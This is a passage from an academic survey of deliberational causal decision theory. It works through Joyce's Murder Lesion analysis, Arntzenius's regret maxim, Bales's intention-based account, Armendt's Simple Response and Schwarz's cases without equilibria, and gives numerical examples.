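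The objection also affects how to interpret the status quo in Skyrms's model, which he took to be the expected utility of the agent's state of indecision. At equilibrium, Johnny's status quo is 0, but he can expect about −9 if he acts as his credences predict. The status quo is therefore not a reliable measure of how well an agent will do if she has to choose now. The model still works with this correction, because it uses the status quo only to determine which acts should gain credence. With two acts, the status quo always lies between their scores, so comparing an act with the status quo is equivalent to comparing it with the other act. Johnny's equilibrium therefore stays at 10/99.

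Plommer accepts that deliberational decision theory may be right about the credences with which a rational agent finishes deliberating. He allows that this vindicates the whole theory if a mixed decision is just those credences. In that case, though, Arntzenius has removed regret only from a state of mind that comes before the act. If a mixed decision is instead something that Johnny can carry out, he will regret it as soon as he makes it.

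This leaves open how Johnny gets from equilibrium to pushing or not pushing. He might keep his credences at equilibrium until it is too late to change his mind. Plommer finds this implausible, because if Johnny sees his hand move towards the button, he should become more confident that he will push, and any increase in that confidence makes not pushing look better. If his credences do shift, he has to go through with an act he now thinks is worse. Under Arntzenius's maxim, a rational person would not do this, but Joyce (2012) denies that such regret shows that a choice is irrational.

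## Joyce's case that foreseen regret can be rational (2012–2019)

Joyce makes his case with a numerical version of Murder Lesion, the companion to Egan's button case. An assassin has a gun aimed at a despot, Alfred, and must decide whether to shoot. She has no moral qualms and cares only about how her fellow citizens will fare. Their lives will improve if she kills Alfred, but he will make their lives much worse if she shoots and misses. One person in five has a brain lesion that strengthens the nerve but makes the hands tremble. Of the people with the lesion, 80% can bring themselves to shoot, and they always miss. Of the people without it, only 10% shoot, and they always hit. The assassin knows all this and has no other evidence about whether she has the lesion.

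| | She has the lesion | She doesn't have the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot | −30 | 10 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 |

Based on the statistics, her credence that she has the lesion and will shoot is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and her credence that she lacks it and will shoot is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so her total credence that she will shoot is 0.24. Her credence that she has the lesion is 0.16 / 0.24 = 2/3 given that she shoots, and 0.04 / 0.76 = 1/19, or about 0.053, given that she refrains.

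If p is her credence that she has the lesion, shooting scores −30p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 40p, which is 2 when p is 0.2. Refraining always scores 0. Egan concludes that causal decision theory tells her to shoot, and that this is wrong because she should expect to miss if she does. Joyce thinks Egan is mistaken about the theory and also about refraining being the only rational choice.

### Evaluating an act and acting on the result

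Egan assumes that the theory requires an agent to perform whichever act scores highest by her current credences. Joyce replaces this with two principles. The first is that an agent should always evaluate her acts using her current credences. The second, which he calls Full Information, is that she should act on that evaluation only if those credences incorporate all the freely available evidence relevant to what her acts are likely to cause.

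Joyce compares the assassin to a blackjack player who has seen that one of her cards is a seven but hasn't looked at the other. She should take another card if her total is 16 or less, and stop if it is 17 or more. She calculates that her chance of having at least 17 is 0.4, so taking a card has the higher expected payoff. Her calculation is correct, but she would be foolish to act on it when she can look at the second card for free.

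The score the assassin has just calculated is like the card the player hasn't looked at. When she finds that shooting scores 2, she learns that she prefers to shoot. If she thinks she is free to do what she judges best, she should become more confident that she will shoot. Since most people who shoot have the lesion, she should also become more confident that she has it.

Joyce considers a version of the case in which the agent's preference is no evidence about the lesion. Suppose a chance device in her brain produces the lesion one time in five at the moment of choice, whatever she prefers. Shooting will then score 2 however long she deliberates. The theory recommends shooting, and this is right, just as it would be if her hands were steady and her gun misfired one time in five. In any version that could be a counterexample to the theory, her preference is evidence about the lesion, and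 Full Information forbids her to act on her first calculation.

The same goes for her later calculations. As long as shooting scores anything other than 0, learning its score should change her credence that she has the lesion, so she hasn't yet taken in all her evidence. She can stop only when 10 − 40p = 0, or p = 0.25.

Joyce concedes that causal decision theorists, including Lewis, often wrote as if only an agent's initial credences mattered. He traces the habit to their focus on Newcomb's problem. If a miss led Alfred to ease his rule slightly for a day, and so was worth 1 instead of −30, shooting would score 10 − 9p. That is above 0 whatever p is, so the assassin could shoot without further deliberation.

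One objection is that a perfectly rational agent already knows the scores of her acts, so she can't learn anything by calculating them. Joyce replies that such an agent could never have the assassin's starting credences. If she did, she would know that shooting scores higher yet think she probably won't shoot, which conflicts with her belief that she is free to do what she thinks best.

### From 0.24 to 0.32

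Joyce uses Skyrms's model to describe how the assassin takes in this evidence. As an example of a rule for revising credences, he gives the Darwin rule, with the lowest utility set at 0. Here that means adding 30 to the utility of every outcome. Shooting then scores 32, refraining scores 30, and the status quo scores 0.24 × 32 + 0.76 × 30 = 30.48. The assassin's new credence that she will shoot is 0.24 × 32 / 30.48 = 0.252.

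Joyce doesn't specify how this should affect her credence that she has the lesion. If she uses Jeffrey conditioning, she keeps the conditional credences of 2/3 and 1/19 fixed, and her new credence in the lesion is 0.252 × 2/3 + 0.748 × 1/19 = 0.207. On the original scale, the score of shooting falls from 2 to 1.71. The table shows how her deliberation continues.

| Round | Credence that she will shoot | Credence that she has the lesion | Score of shooting |
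|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.240 | 0.200 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.252 | 0.207 | 1.71 |
| 2 | 0.263 | 0.214 | 1.45 |
| 5 | 0.287 | 0.229 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.308 | 0.242 | 0.34 |
| Limit | 0.321 | 0.250 | 0 |

At the limit, shooting, refraining and any mixture of the two score 0. With the "constrained" method, she would instead hold fixed how likely people with and without the lesion are to shoot. Her credence in the lesion would still end at 0.25, so her credence in shooting would end at 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.275.

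Joyce leaned towards the constrained method in 2009, but in 2012 he gave a reason to doubt it. Suppose again that a miss is worth 1, so shooting dominates. Under the constrained method, the assassin could never be more than 80% confident that she will shoot, because only 80% of people with the lesion do. She would know that shooting was her best option and still think there was at least a 20% chance that she wouldn't do it. Joyce thinks she couldn't then regard herself as fully free.

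The table also shows that, with this rule, shooting scores higher than refraining in every round, so the assassin would shoot if she stopped at any point and acted on her current scores. She approaches equilibrium but never reaches it. Joyce describes the equilibrium as the limiting point of an idealised process, and his claim that she may refrain depends on treating her as if she had reached it.

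### Why regret needs no separate penalty

Joyce accepts that the assassin will regret whatever she does. If she keeps the same conditional credences, the score of shooting drops from 0 to −16.67 when she decides to shoot and rises to 7.89 when she decides to refrain. Neither act is ratifiable, so Harper's requirement would forbid both. Joyce thinks the requirement counts the same consideration twice.

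As in Johnny's case, an act's present score is already the weighted average of the scores it would have after each possible decision. At equilibrium, the assassin's credence that she will shoot is 9/28, so the score of shooting is

(9/28) × (−16.67) + (19/28) × 7.89 = −5.36 + 5.36 = 0.

She would regret shooting more than she would regret refraining, but she is less likely to shoot, and the two effects cancel out. The possibility of regret has already reduced shooting's score by 5.36, so marking it down again for being unratifiable would count that possibility twice.

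Joyce argues that giving an option extra credit for being ratifiable would also be double counting. Suppose the assassin has a coin that would make her shoot with probability 9/28, and that choosing to use it is no evidence about the lesion. If she chose the coin, her credence that she has the lesion would stay at 0.25, so she would not regret her choice. But every option would still score 0, so she shouldn't pay even a penny for the coin. She would also have no reason to act on its result.

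In 2009 Joyce distinguished a strong ban on choices one will regret from a weaker ban that applies only if some alternative wouldn't lead to regret. He rejected the strong ban at the time, and by 2012 he had rejected the weak one too. An example from Anil Gupta, which Egan discusses, helps show why. An agent can smoke a cigar, smoke a cigarette or not smoke. People inclined to choose cigars would be slightly better off with cigarettes, and vice versa, and both groups would be much worse off not smoking. People inclined not to smoke would be slightly worse off if they did. Not smoking is the only ratifiable option, but Joyce thinks it would be crazy for someone who is almost certain that she will smoke. She thinks she is probably one of the people for whom not smoking would be much worse, and the option's low score already reflects this.

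Joyce then separates two principles that one might find in Arntzenius's maxim:

- No Regrets I forbids an act if the agent knows that she will later have more evidence about its consequences and will then rank another act above it.
- No Regrets II forbids the act only if this knowledge should make her rank another act above it now.

Suppose you are about to eat a bhut jolokia, an extremely hot chilli, and an expert warns you that you will regret it. The warning should lower your estimate of how good eating it would be, so No Regrets I and No Regrets II both forbid you to eat it. In Murder Lesion, the assassin knows that she will regret shooting, but shooting is still tied with refraining after she has taken this into account. Only No Regrets I forbids her to shoot. Weak Desire Reflection, the principle that an act's present score should match the average of its later scores, supports only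 No Regrets II.

### When regret is warranted

Joyce also argues that the assassin needn't be deterred by regret that may turn out to be unwarranted. In his sense, regret is warranted if it would still be appropriate once she knew all the relevant facts about the state of the world. Regret about shooting would be warranted if she has the lesion, and regret about refraining would be warranted if she doesn't. At equilibrium, her credence that she has the lesion is 25%. If she has it, shooting leaves her 30 worse off than refraining, and if she doesn't, refraining leaves her 10 worse off than shooting. The expected loss is 0.25 × 30 = 7.5 for shooting and 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 for refraining. So she can be certain that she will regret her choice without being certain that the regret will be warranted.

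These percentages are her credences before she decides. Given that she shoots, her credence that she has the lesion is 2/3, and given that she refrains, her credence that she doesn't have it is 18/19. So whichever act she supposes she performs, she should think her regret will probably be warranted. Joyce denies that she should strongly believe either "If I decide to shoot, my regret will be warranted" or the corresponding claim about refraining. His denial makes sense if these claims are about the effects of her decision, since deciding to shoot wouldn't give her the lesion, but it makes less sense if they are about what she should expect if she shoots.

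Joyce also says that, before deciding, the agent doesn't fully trust the beliefs that would lead to her later regret. I find this unconvincing, because she would arrive at those beliefs by conditionalising on more evidence. Arntzenius's comparison with a better-informed friend suggests that she should trust them.

His stronger argument is that she can't have this evidence in time to use it. If her decision is irrevocable, she gets the evidence only when it is too late to change her mind, and until then she can rely only on her equilibrium credences. If she can still change her mind, then deciding to shoot makes her lean towards refraining, which makes shooting more attractive again, and she returns to equilibrium.

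### Picking, and the disagreement with Arntzenius

Joyce and Arntzenius agree about where the assassin's deliberation should end. Joyce lists three disagreements:

- Arntzenius thinks unstable decisions show that causal decision theory is unsatisfactory. Joyce thinks the theory handles them correctly, by allowing either act.
- Arntzenius adds a requirement to be in equilibrium at the end of deliberation. Joyce thinks the theory already includes this requirement, because it tells agents to act on their best information about what their acts will cause.
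- Arntzenius holds that a rational person can't foresee regretting her decision. Joyce thinks that if avoiding regret ever conflicts with maximising causal expected utility, maximising should always win.

Arntzenius's theory gives Johnny a credence but doesn't determine whether he may push the button. On Joyce's view, any act with positive credence at equilibrium is permissible. When several acts tie, the agent should "pick" one, by which Joyce means selecting it through a process that doesn't reflect her reasons for acting, such as tossing a coin. Otherwise she would be stuck like Buridan's ass, unable to choose between two equally attractive haystacks.

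In his 2009 talk, Joyce had argued that a rational agent would end up leaning towards refraining, though not strongly enough to make shooting irrational. He used different figures, with 30% of people having the lesion, 70% of them shooting, and utilities of 10 for a hit and −10 for a miss. This was a weak concession to Egan because it depends on how the agent updates. With constrained updating, her final credence in shooting is 0.4. With Jeffrey conditioning, which Joyce didn't rule out, it is 0.6, so she leans towards shooting.

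### Is shooting plainly wrong?

Many people will reject any theory that permits the assassin to shoot. Joyce doesn't think their intuition is good evidence. He cites decades of psychological research showing that people make systematic errors in evaluating acts that often persist after reflection. For example, people continue with failing projects because of what they have already spent, and reverse their preferences when someone describes the same options differently. Refraining looks like the status quo and shooting looks like a gamble, and people tend to be too averse to risk in such situations.

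To test this, Joyce redescribes the problem so that shooting prevents a loss. Life is already good, but Alfred is on his way to murder ten innocent people. Killing him would keep things as they are, which is worth 0. Letting him go is worth −10, and shooting and missing is worth −40, because he would then murder the ten and also make life terrible for everyone. Every utility is 10 lower than before, so the differences between the options are unchanged. Joyce reports that at least some people are no longer comfortable with refraining.

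Joyce gives no data, however, and the new story changes the case itself, not just its description. The assassin now has to let ten people die if she refrains, and many people will think that this matters morally, whatever numbers he assigns to the outcomes. A different reaction to the new story therefore wouldn't show that the original reaction was a mistake.

Joyce also suggests that people don't really accept the initial credence of 0.2. He thinks they confuse the chance of having the lesion with the chance of having it given that one shoots. They sense that 0.2 is too low but can't tell what would be right, so they choose the safe option. This fits his result that the credence should rise to 0.25, but at 0.25 shooting is still no worse than refraining.

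The intuition is strongest when the correlation is nearly perfect. Suppose that, at equilibrium, the assassin's credence that she has the lesion is still 0.25, and her credence that she will shoot is 0.999 if she has it and 0.001 if she doesn't. If she then decides to shoot, she will be about 99.7% confident that she has the lesion and will miss. (Joyce says better than 99.9%, which is true only of her confidence that she lacks the lesion if she refrains.) Joyce maintains that she may still shoot, and that this holds even if the chance that someone who shoots will kill Alfred is less than one in a billion.

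His reason is that the risk of punishment exactly balances the risk of a missed opportunity. If 1,000 assassins in this equilibrium act as their credences predict, about 250 shoot and about 750 refrain. Nearly all the shooters miss and lose 30 each, while nearly all those who refrain could have gained 10 each by shooting. Each group could have done better by about 7,500 in total.

An objector can reply that it is better to be among the people who refrained, who ended up with 0, than among those who shot, who ended up with about −30. But the people who refrained mostly lacked the lesion and would have done even better if they had shot. Causal decision theorists make a similar point about people who leave the dollar behind in Newcomb's problem and go home richer. Here, though, they have to defend shooting without appealing to dominance, because shooting is worse than refraining if the agent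 has the lesion.

Joyce suspects that people resist his conclusion because they can't imagine such a strong correlation and still see the assassin as free. If the lesion seems to determine what she does, it is unclear whether she has a decision to make, so the case is no objection to a theory of decision. This reply is risky for a causal decision theorist, because one could also use it to dismiss Newcomb's problem with a nearly perfect predictor.

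### Bales on intentions

Bales (2018), in *Intentions and instability*, accepts that Joyce's view has a problem if it permits the reckless act. Bales proposes that decision theory evaluates the forming of intentions, not acts, which would allow a causal decision theorist to agree with Egan that a rational agent will refrain.

The motivation comes from Brian Hedden, who argues that an agent's options are decisions because she knows which decisions she can make. She can be wrong, however, about which acts she can perform. If her options were the acts she can in fact perform, the theory might recommend one she doesn't know she can perform. If they were the acts she thinks she can perform, it might recommend an impossible one. Bales adds that making a decision is naturally understood as forming an intention.

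Bales's example is a variant of Egan's button case. Lil can press a button that permanently deactivates all androids. She is 99% confident that she is human, but only an android would be likely to press. Pressing is worth 5 if she is human and −95 if she is an android, and refraining is worth 0. Intending to press scores 0.01 × (−95) + 0.99 × 5 = 4, so she forms that intention. She then becomes 99% confident that she is an android. Keeping the intention now scores 0.99 × (−95) + 0.01 × 5 = −94, while giving it up scores 0.

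So far this is like the first steps of Joyce's deliberation. To stop Lil from changing her mind again, Bales draws on Michael Bratman's and Richard Holton's accounts of intention. They hold that once a person has formed an intention, she will carry it out unless she reconsiders it. People rarely decide whether to reconsider but follow habits, which can be more or less rational. Bales proposes that a rational person tends to reconsider when she now thinks much more is at stake than she did when she formed the intention, and tends not to when she thinks much less is at stake. If the stakes are similar, she may do either.

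Two examples about drinking support this rule. Gareth intends not to drive home if he has more than two beers, because he knows he might kill someone. Once drunk, he thinks the danger is exaggerated and wants to avoid a minor inconvenience. He shouldn't reconsider, because he thought much more was at stake when he formed the intention. Intan intends not to dance when drunk, to avoid embarrassment, and later comes to think that letting go would be good for her mental health. It would be fine for her to reconsider, because the stakes she sees at the two times are similar.

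When Lil forms the intention to press, she thinks getting rid of the androids is at stake. Once she has formed it, she thinks her life is at stake, so she reconsiders and decides to refrain. She then becomes confident that she is human and that only the survival of the androids is at stake. Since this matters much less to her than her life did, she doesn't reconsider again, and she refrains.

Bales answers three objections:

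- It seems a waste of effort for Lil to form an intention that she is going to abandon. Bales replies that, if she foresees this, she will expect to refrain whichever intention she forms. If changing her mind costs 1, intending to press scores −1 and intending to refrain scores 0, so she intends to refrain from the start.
- Lil could foresee that her beliefs would change, so perhaps she already took this into account and shouldn't reconsider. Bales compares her to a boy who resolves never to date girls, knowing that he will probably want to when he is older. He should still reconsider when the time comes, because much more is then at stake for him.
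- Causal decision theory might itself determine whether Lil should reconsider. Bales replies that the theory evaluates decisions and not habits, and admits that the defence wouldn't work for a broader version of the theory that also evaluated habits.

This makes refraining the only rational outcome for Lil, which is closer to what most people think than Joyce's view that she may do either. But only the rule about stakes prevents her from pressing. If she reconsidered her intention to refrain, she would be confident that she was human, and causal decision theory would again favour pressing. The rule also depends on the large difference between losing her life and failing to get rid of the androids. In Death in Damascus, the man has roughly the same amount at stake whichever city he intends to be in, so the rule allows him to reconsider or not, and doesn't settle where he should go.

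### Armendt's defence of the unamended theory

Armendt thinks causal decision theory needs neither Joyce's Full Information nor Arntzenius's equilibrium requirement. According to what he calls the Simple Response, the theory endorses whichever act scores highest by the agent's current credences, whether or not she is in equilibrium. If she deliberates further and her credences change, it may endorse a different act. Armendt thinks Egan wrongly applies an endorsement based on the agent's initial beliefs to a later time, when she has come to expect to miss.

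Armendt also explains the intuition against shooting in a way he thinks is better than Joyce's appeal to risk aversion. People notice that someone who prefers to shoot probably has the lesion and will miss, so they conclude that she should refrain. But this is only the first step in her deliberation. If she decides to refrain for that reason, her decision is evidence that she doesn't have the lesion, and shooting looks better again. Egan has given no reason for her to stop deliberating when refraining looks better.

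This explanation requires a large first change in the assassin's credence that she will shoot. With Joyce's numbers and Jeffrey conditioning, refraining beats shooting only if that credence is above 0.32. It passes 0.32 if she goes straight from preferring to shoot to being fairly sure that she will. With Joyce's gradual rule it never does, and whenever she stops deliberating, the Simple Response endorses shooting. Armendt accepts such endorsements and thinks they aren't counterintuitive given what the agent believes at the time. That may not satisfy Egan, since she reaches the act he objects to after deliberating a little and then stopping.

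Armendt agrees with Joyce and Arntzenius that an agent who deliberates attentively and for long enough will reach equilibrium in cases like this, and that her options will then tie. He rejects Arntzenius's view that she must be in equilibrium to assess her options rationally, and he agrees with Joyce that foreseeable regret does not make a choice irrational. But he argues, against Joyce, that Full Information is an addition to causal decision theory and not a part of it, however good it may be as advice. Full Information applies only to free information, and deliberation usually isn't free, since it at least takes time one could spend on other things. If the assassin has only a moment before Alfred leaves, it can be rational for her to act on the scores she has. Armendt expects that Joyce would agree.

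The equilibrium can also be hard to find. The assassin's 9/28 comes from a small problem with simple numbers, and most real decisions are more complicated. Armendt advises agents to "just pick" as soon as they recognise that a problem has this structure, since at equilibrium they would only have picking left to do. He thinks Joyce and Arntzenius can endorse this advice too. The advice fits slightly awkwardly with the Simple Response, because an assassin who picks before her credences have changed might refrain when her current scores favour shooting. It makes more sense as a shortcut to what she would conclude if she kept deliberating.

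Armendt acknowledges that people won't always recognise when the shortcut applies, and may sometimes use it when it doesn't. With more than two options, the shortcut may not be enough on its own, because some acts may score lower than others at equilibrium and the agent has to know which ones to exclude before she picks. There may also be no stable equilibrium for a given way of revising one's credences.

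## When deliberation has several end points or none (1982–2025)

Joyce, Arntzenius and Armendt all hold that the assassin in Murder Lesion reaches the same equilibrium, which is the only one in that case. A few other decisions may have no equilibrium, and some have several, in which case the one the agent reaches depends on where she starts.

### A helpful predictor

Suppose a predictor who is 90% reliable wants the agent to win a prize. If he expected her to go left, he put a prize worth 10 on the left. If he expected her to go right, he put a prize worth 12 on the right. The other side is empty.

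Let x be her credence that she will go right. Her credence that the prize is on the right is then 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.1 + 0.8x, and the causal expected utilities are

- left: 10 × (0.9 − 0.8x) = 9 − 8x
- right: 12 × (0.1 + 0.8x) = 1.2 + 9.6x.

They are equal when x = 7.8 / 17.6, or about 0.443.

| Credence that she will go right | Score of left | Score of right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1.2 |
| 0.443 | 5.45 | 5.45 |
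| 1 | 1 | 10.8 |

Leaning towards a side makes it look better in this case, whereas leaning towards a city in Damascus makes it look worse. If the agent's initial credence in going right is below 0.443, left scores higher, so she leans further left and ends up certain that she will go left, which is worth 9. If she starts above 0.443, she ends up certain that she will go right, which is worth 10.8. At exactly 0.443 the scores tie and her credences don't move, but even the smallest change in them leads her to one side or the other. Large steps do no harm here, because every step takes her further from the tie.

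Both acts are ratifiable. Someone who has settled on left expects no regret, because right would score only 1.2. She therefore satisfies Arntzenius's maxim, even though she expects 1.8 less than she would if she had settled on right. If something is wrong with going left, it must be something other than foreseeable regret.

With three or more acts, the end point can also depend on the rule for revising credences, even among rules that seek the good. Suppose a perfect predictor has put a prize behind whichever of three doors he expects the agent to open. The prize is worth 10 if it is behind the first door, 30 behind the second and 1 behind the third. She starts with credences of 0.32, 0.10 and 0.58, so the doors score 3.2, 3 and 0.58. The Darwin rule multiplies her credence in each door in proportion to that door's score, so the first door keeps its narrow lead over the second and she ends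 up there, with 10. The Nash rule adds similar amounts to her credences in the first two doors before rescaling, which raises the second by a much larger proportion because it started lower. With k = 10, one round takes these credences to 0.368 and 0.182. The second door now scores 5.45 against 3.68 for the first, and she goes on to collect 30.

### May a causal theorist choose the best equilibrium?

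Arntzenius saw that an agent's rule and starting credences could leave her in a worse equilibrium than necessary, and thought this would be "a bit unfortunate" for an ideally rational person. Since he thought such a person is in equilibrium all along, he also required that no other equilibrium have higher utility. The agent with the helpful predictor should therefore be certain that she will go right.

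It's hard to see how a causal decision theorist can argue for this answer, though it's the one most people would want. The requirement compares 9 with 10.8, which are the scores of two acts, each calculated from a different state of belief. They are also the acts' evidential expected utilities. A causal decision theorist is supposed to compare acts using a single set of credences. If the agent is certain that she will go left, she thinks the prize is probably there, so she has no reason, given her credences, to go right. She might be better off with different credences, but that isn't normally a reason to have them.

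Arntzenius could reply that an ideal agent doesn't switch from one equilibrium to another. She knows that she is rational, so she has always expected to go right, and the predictor has always expected it too. These beliefs support one another, but so do those of an agent who has always expected to go left. Something other than seeking the good must explain why only one of these agents is rational.

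The concession to evidential decision theory is at least limited. Newcomb's problem has a single causal equilibrium, in which Mary is certain that she will take both boxes, so Arntzenius's requirement makes no difference there. The requirement resembles Weirich's second stage, which also uses evidential-style comparisons only among acts that have passed a causal test.

The requirement causes trouble in games, as Arntzenius partly acknowledges. In the game Pacuit uses, Ann prefers the equilibrium in which she chooses Up and Bob chooses Left, and Bob prefers the one with Down and Right. If each plays for their preferred equilibrium, they choose Up and Right and both get nothing. Arntzenius solves this coordination problem by assuming that the players share their starting credences and know each other's rules. But then the starting credences determine which equilibrium they reach, and he had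 hoped to free the ideally rational agent from that kind of dependence.

### Advice that depends on what you expect to do

In *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, Hare and Hedden (2015) call decisions like the one between left and right self-reinforcing. They discuss what a person "subjectively ought" to do, which depends on her beliefs rather than on the facts. A hungry guest subjectively ought to accept a delicious-looking hors d'oeuvre even if, unknown to her, it will give her botulism. Hare and Hedden examine theories that imply what they call Decision Dependence, the claim that what a person subjectively ought to do at a time sometimes depends on what she believes she will do at that time.

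Causal decision theory implies that if the agent expects to go left, she ought to go left, and likewise for right. The worry is that such a theory can't correct anyone. Suppose her only reason for expecting to go left is that the theory recommends it. The theory recommends it only because she expects to go left, so the recommendation and the expectation depend on each other.

A causal decision theorist can point out that her expectation is evidence about where the prize is, and no sensible theory requires people to ignore such evidence. This is persuasive if the expectation has an independent basis, for example if the predictor has watched her go left on every previous occasion. It is less persuasive if she has no such history and could just as easily have begun with a credence of 0.5.

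Avoiding Decision Dependence may also have a drawback. Gallow, in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, argues that no plausible theory can both satisfy Savage's Sure Thing Principle and give advice that stays the same as the agent makes up her mind. Roughly, the principle tells her to prefer one act to another if she would prefer it both on learning that some event occurs and on learning that it doesn't. Evidential decision theory violates the principle in Newcomb's problem, since Mary prefers box A alone until she looks inside, and then prefers both boxes whatever she sees.

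### Predictors who react abruptly

Brouwer's theorem guarantees an equilibrium only if small changes in the agent's credences never make her revised credences jump. A predictor who responds to her credences, and not just to her act, could break this condition. Suppose he puts a prize worth 12 on the right if her final credence in going right is below 1/2, and a prize worth 10 on the left otherwise. While her credence in going right is below 1/2, she is sure that the prize is on the right, so her credence rises. Once it reaches 1/2, she is sure that the prize is on the left, so it falls again, and no credence is an equilibrium.

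Arntzenius allows predictors who respond to an agent's credences, but not ones who respond this abruptly. He says that the laws of our world are plausibly continuous, and that no physical system that obeys continuous laws could be such a predictor.

A real predictor would then have to blur the threshold a little. Suppose the chance that the prize is on the left rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the agent's credence in going right goes from 0.49 to 0.51. There is now an equilibrium at a credence of about 0.501, where the chance is 6/11 and both sides score 5.45. In Damascus, the Nash rule converges near the equilibrium if k is above about 2.4. Here k has to be above about 138 because the scores change so quickly near the threshold, so the agent may well keep jumping over the equilibrium that continuity provides.

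The appeal to physics also does not address the whole problem. Decision theory advises people on the basis of what they believe, and someone who believed, even wrongly, that she faced an abrupt predictor would still have to decide where to go.

### When someone can foresee how you will stop dithering

Schwarz's examples in the 2021 blog post *Decision problems without equilibria* involve no jumps. He treats indecision as a real mental state that causes acts much as a decision does, except that the resulting act is a matter of chance from the agent's perspective. If the man in Damascus is evenly torn between the two cities, he has an even chance of ending up in each.

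Suppose dying is worth −10, surviving is worth 0, travel is free and Death is a perfect predictor. Skyrms would score an even state of indecision at −5, the average of the scores of the two cities. Schwarz thinks this is wrong if Death can foresee how the man's indecision will resolve. The man is then certain to die, so his indecision is worth −10. But he doesn't know where Death is waiting, so going straight to either city would score −5. He would rather choose one of them than remain torn, and as soon as he chooses one he would rather be in the other. No act is ratifiable and no state of indecision is stable. Plommer objects to mixed decisions on the same grounds, that the average leaves out the correlation between what the agent finally does and the state of the world.

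In a sharper version, Death always predicts correctly how the man's indecision will resolve itself, but is only 60% reliable when the man chooses a city outright. Choosing outright then gives him a 40% chance of survival, and staying undecided gives him none. Arguably he should just choose a city, even though he will think that the other one would have given him a 60% chance.

Gallow objected in a comment on Schwarz's post that an equilibrium still exists. If indecision is added to the list of options, with a score of −10 wherever Death is, the fixed-point theorem still applies. The equilibrium gives indecision a credence of 0 and each city a credence of 1/2. But having those credences seems to be the same as being undecided, so the theory would both require and forbid indecision. Gallow concluded that a deliberational theorist shouldn't count indecision as an option. Schwarz agreed, but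 replied that a theory can still recommend indecision as the solution, but only if it takes account of what happens to people who are undecided.

Arntzenius could avoid the argument by saying that a mixed decision is only a set of credences, and that no further process turns it into an act. Schwarz objects that decision theory should connect an agent's beliefs and desires to what she does, while this version connects them only to what she expects to do. He adds that the difficulty remains. Suppose Death's sister strikes down anyone who finishes deliberating without being sure what he will do. The man then needs to become sure which city he will go to, but neither city is ratifiable.

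Schwarz lists several things one might say about such problems without settling on any of them:

- every option is forbidden, so the agent faces a dilemma
- decision theory has nothing to say
- it is indeterminate what is permitted
- some backup rule selects among the unstable options.

The last of these would help a man who must be in one place or another tomorrow, but a rule that permits unratifiable acts when no ratifiable act is available might also permit them when one is. Schwarz tests this with a case in which the god Dionysos has probably foreseen where the agent will go, even if she gets there through indecision. If he expected her in Aleppo or Damascus, he will make her take part in a mildly unpleasant orgy there. If he expected her in Homs, he will release a gas that kills everyone in Aleppo and Damascus. She faces torture in Homs whatever he expected.

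| | Predicted Aleppo | Predicted Damascus | Predicted Homs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | −1 | 0 | −25 |
| Damascus | 0 | −1 | −25 |
| Homs | −10 | −10 | −20 |

Homs is the only ratifiable act, because someone who decides to go there should expect the gas. Schwarz is tempted to call going there crazy, but he also sees how to defend it. The agent could say that the gas is already in place, that she can't do anything about it, and that she is making the best of the bad options a god has given her for being rational. People who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem say the same about the missing million.

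Schwarz thinks, though he isn't sure, that Homs is the only equilibrium, and that in any case no state of indecision is stable if it gives Homs less than a 60% chance. By his own test, this seems to be wrong. If Dionysos is a perfect predictor, a state with a 10% chance of Homs and a 45% chance of each of the other cities is worth 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−20) = −2.9. From that state, going straight to Aleppo or Damascus scores −2.95 and going straight to Homs scores −11, so no act beats staying undecided. This solution is strange, since Homs is by far her worst option and she keeps a 10% chance of going there. The example may show that the test is too easy to pass.

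He also suggests evaluating groups of options. Given that the agent will go to Aleppo or Damascus, with equal probability, each of the two scores −0.5 and Homs scores −10. The pair is therefore ratifiable even though neither member is. The agent could find the best ratifiable group, rule out all other options, and choose freely within the group if no state of indecision between its members is stable. Weirich's idea of an unopposed act gives the same result here, because regret about Aleppo or Damascus leads only to the other and back again.

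### Knowing your own mind

All these results assume that the agent's act remains evidence about the state of the world throughout her deliberation. In the early 1980s, Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey argued that a sophisticated agent's act stops being evidence before she finishes deliberating. They were defending evidential decision theory and hoped to show that its followers would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

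Suppose you feel a tickle in your little finger if and only if the predictor has put the money in the box. Once you know whether you have the tickle, your choice tells you nothing more about the box. Eells thought that a rational agent always has something that does the same job. Whatever allows the predictor to foresee her choice must affect that choice through her beliefs and desires, since these are what a rational agent acts on. If T is a full description of those beliefs and desires, S a state and A an act, then

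Cr(S | A and T) = Cr(S | T).

Philosophers call T a metatickle. If an agent knows T, her credence in each state does not depend on which act she supposes she performs. Each act's evidential and causal expected utilities are therefore equal, and by either measure Mary should take both boxes.

David Lewis accepted that this shows a fully rational agent can't face a Newcomb problem, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational. Their choices may be affected by something besides their beliefs and desires, or they may be unable to tell how strong their desires are. Huttegger replies that causal decision theory is also demanding, since few people can work out all the relevant causal relationships, and that a fair comparison should use the best version of each theory.

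In 1982, Brian Skyrms raised a different problem, which arises even for an agent with perfect self-knowledge. He took Eells and Jeffrey to mean that the correlation between act and state fades as the agent becomes certain what she will do. Let the gap be the difference between Mary's credence in the $10 given that she takes A alone and her credence in it given that she takes both. By the evidential rule, taking A alone scores higher than taking both if the gap is above 0.1. Suppose the gap is 0.8 when she is evenly undecided and shrinks smoothly to 0 as she approaches certainty either way. For example, if y is her credence that she will take both boxes, the gap might be 3.2y(1 − y).

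If Mary starts out undecided, taking A alone scores higher and y falls. The gap shrinks as y falls, and reaches 0.1 when y is about 0.032. If y fell further, taking both would score higher and y would rise again. So Mary ends up almost sure that she will take A alone but, in Skyrms's words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". She becomes certain of taking both boxes only if y starts above 0.968. An evidential deliberator can therefore know her own state of mind and still lean heavily towards an act that causal decision theory forbids.

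Eells replied in 1984 with a model in which the agent also feels some urgency to act, and so avoids staying undecided. Huttegger objects that evidential decision theory doesn't include how urgently an agent wants to decide. It is also unclear why urgency should push the agent towards both boxes rather than one.

### Letting the correlation fade

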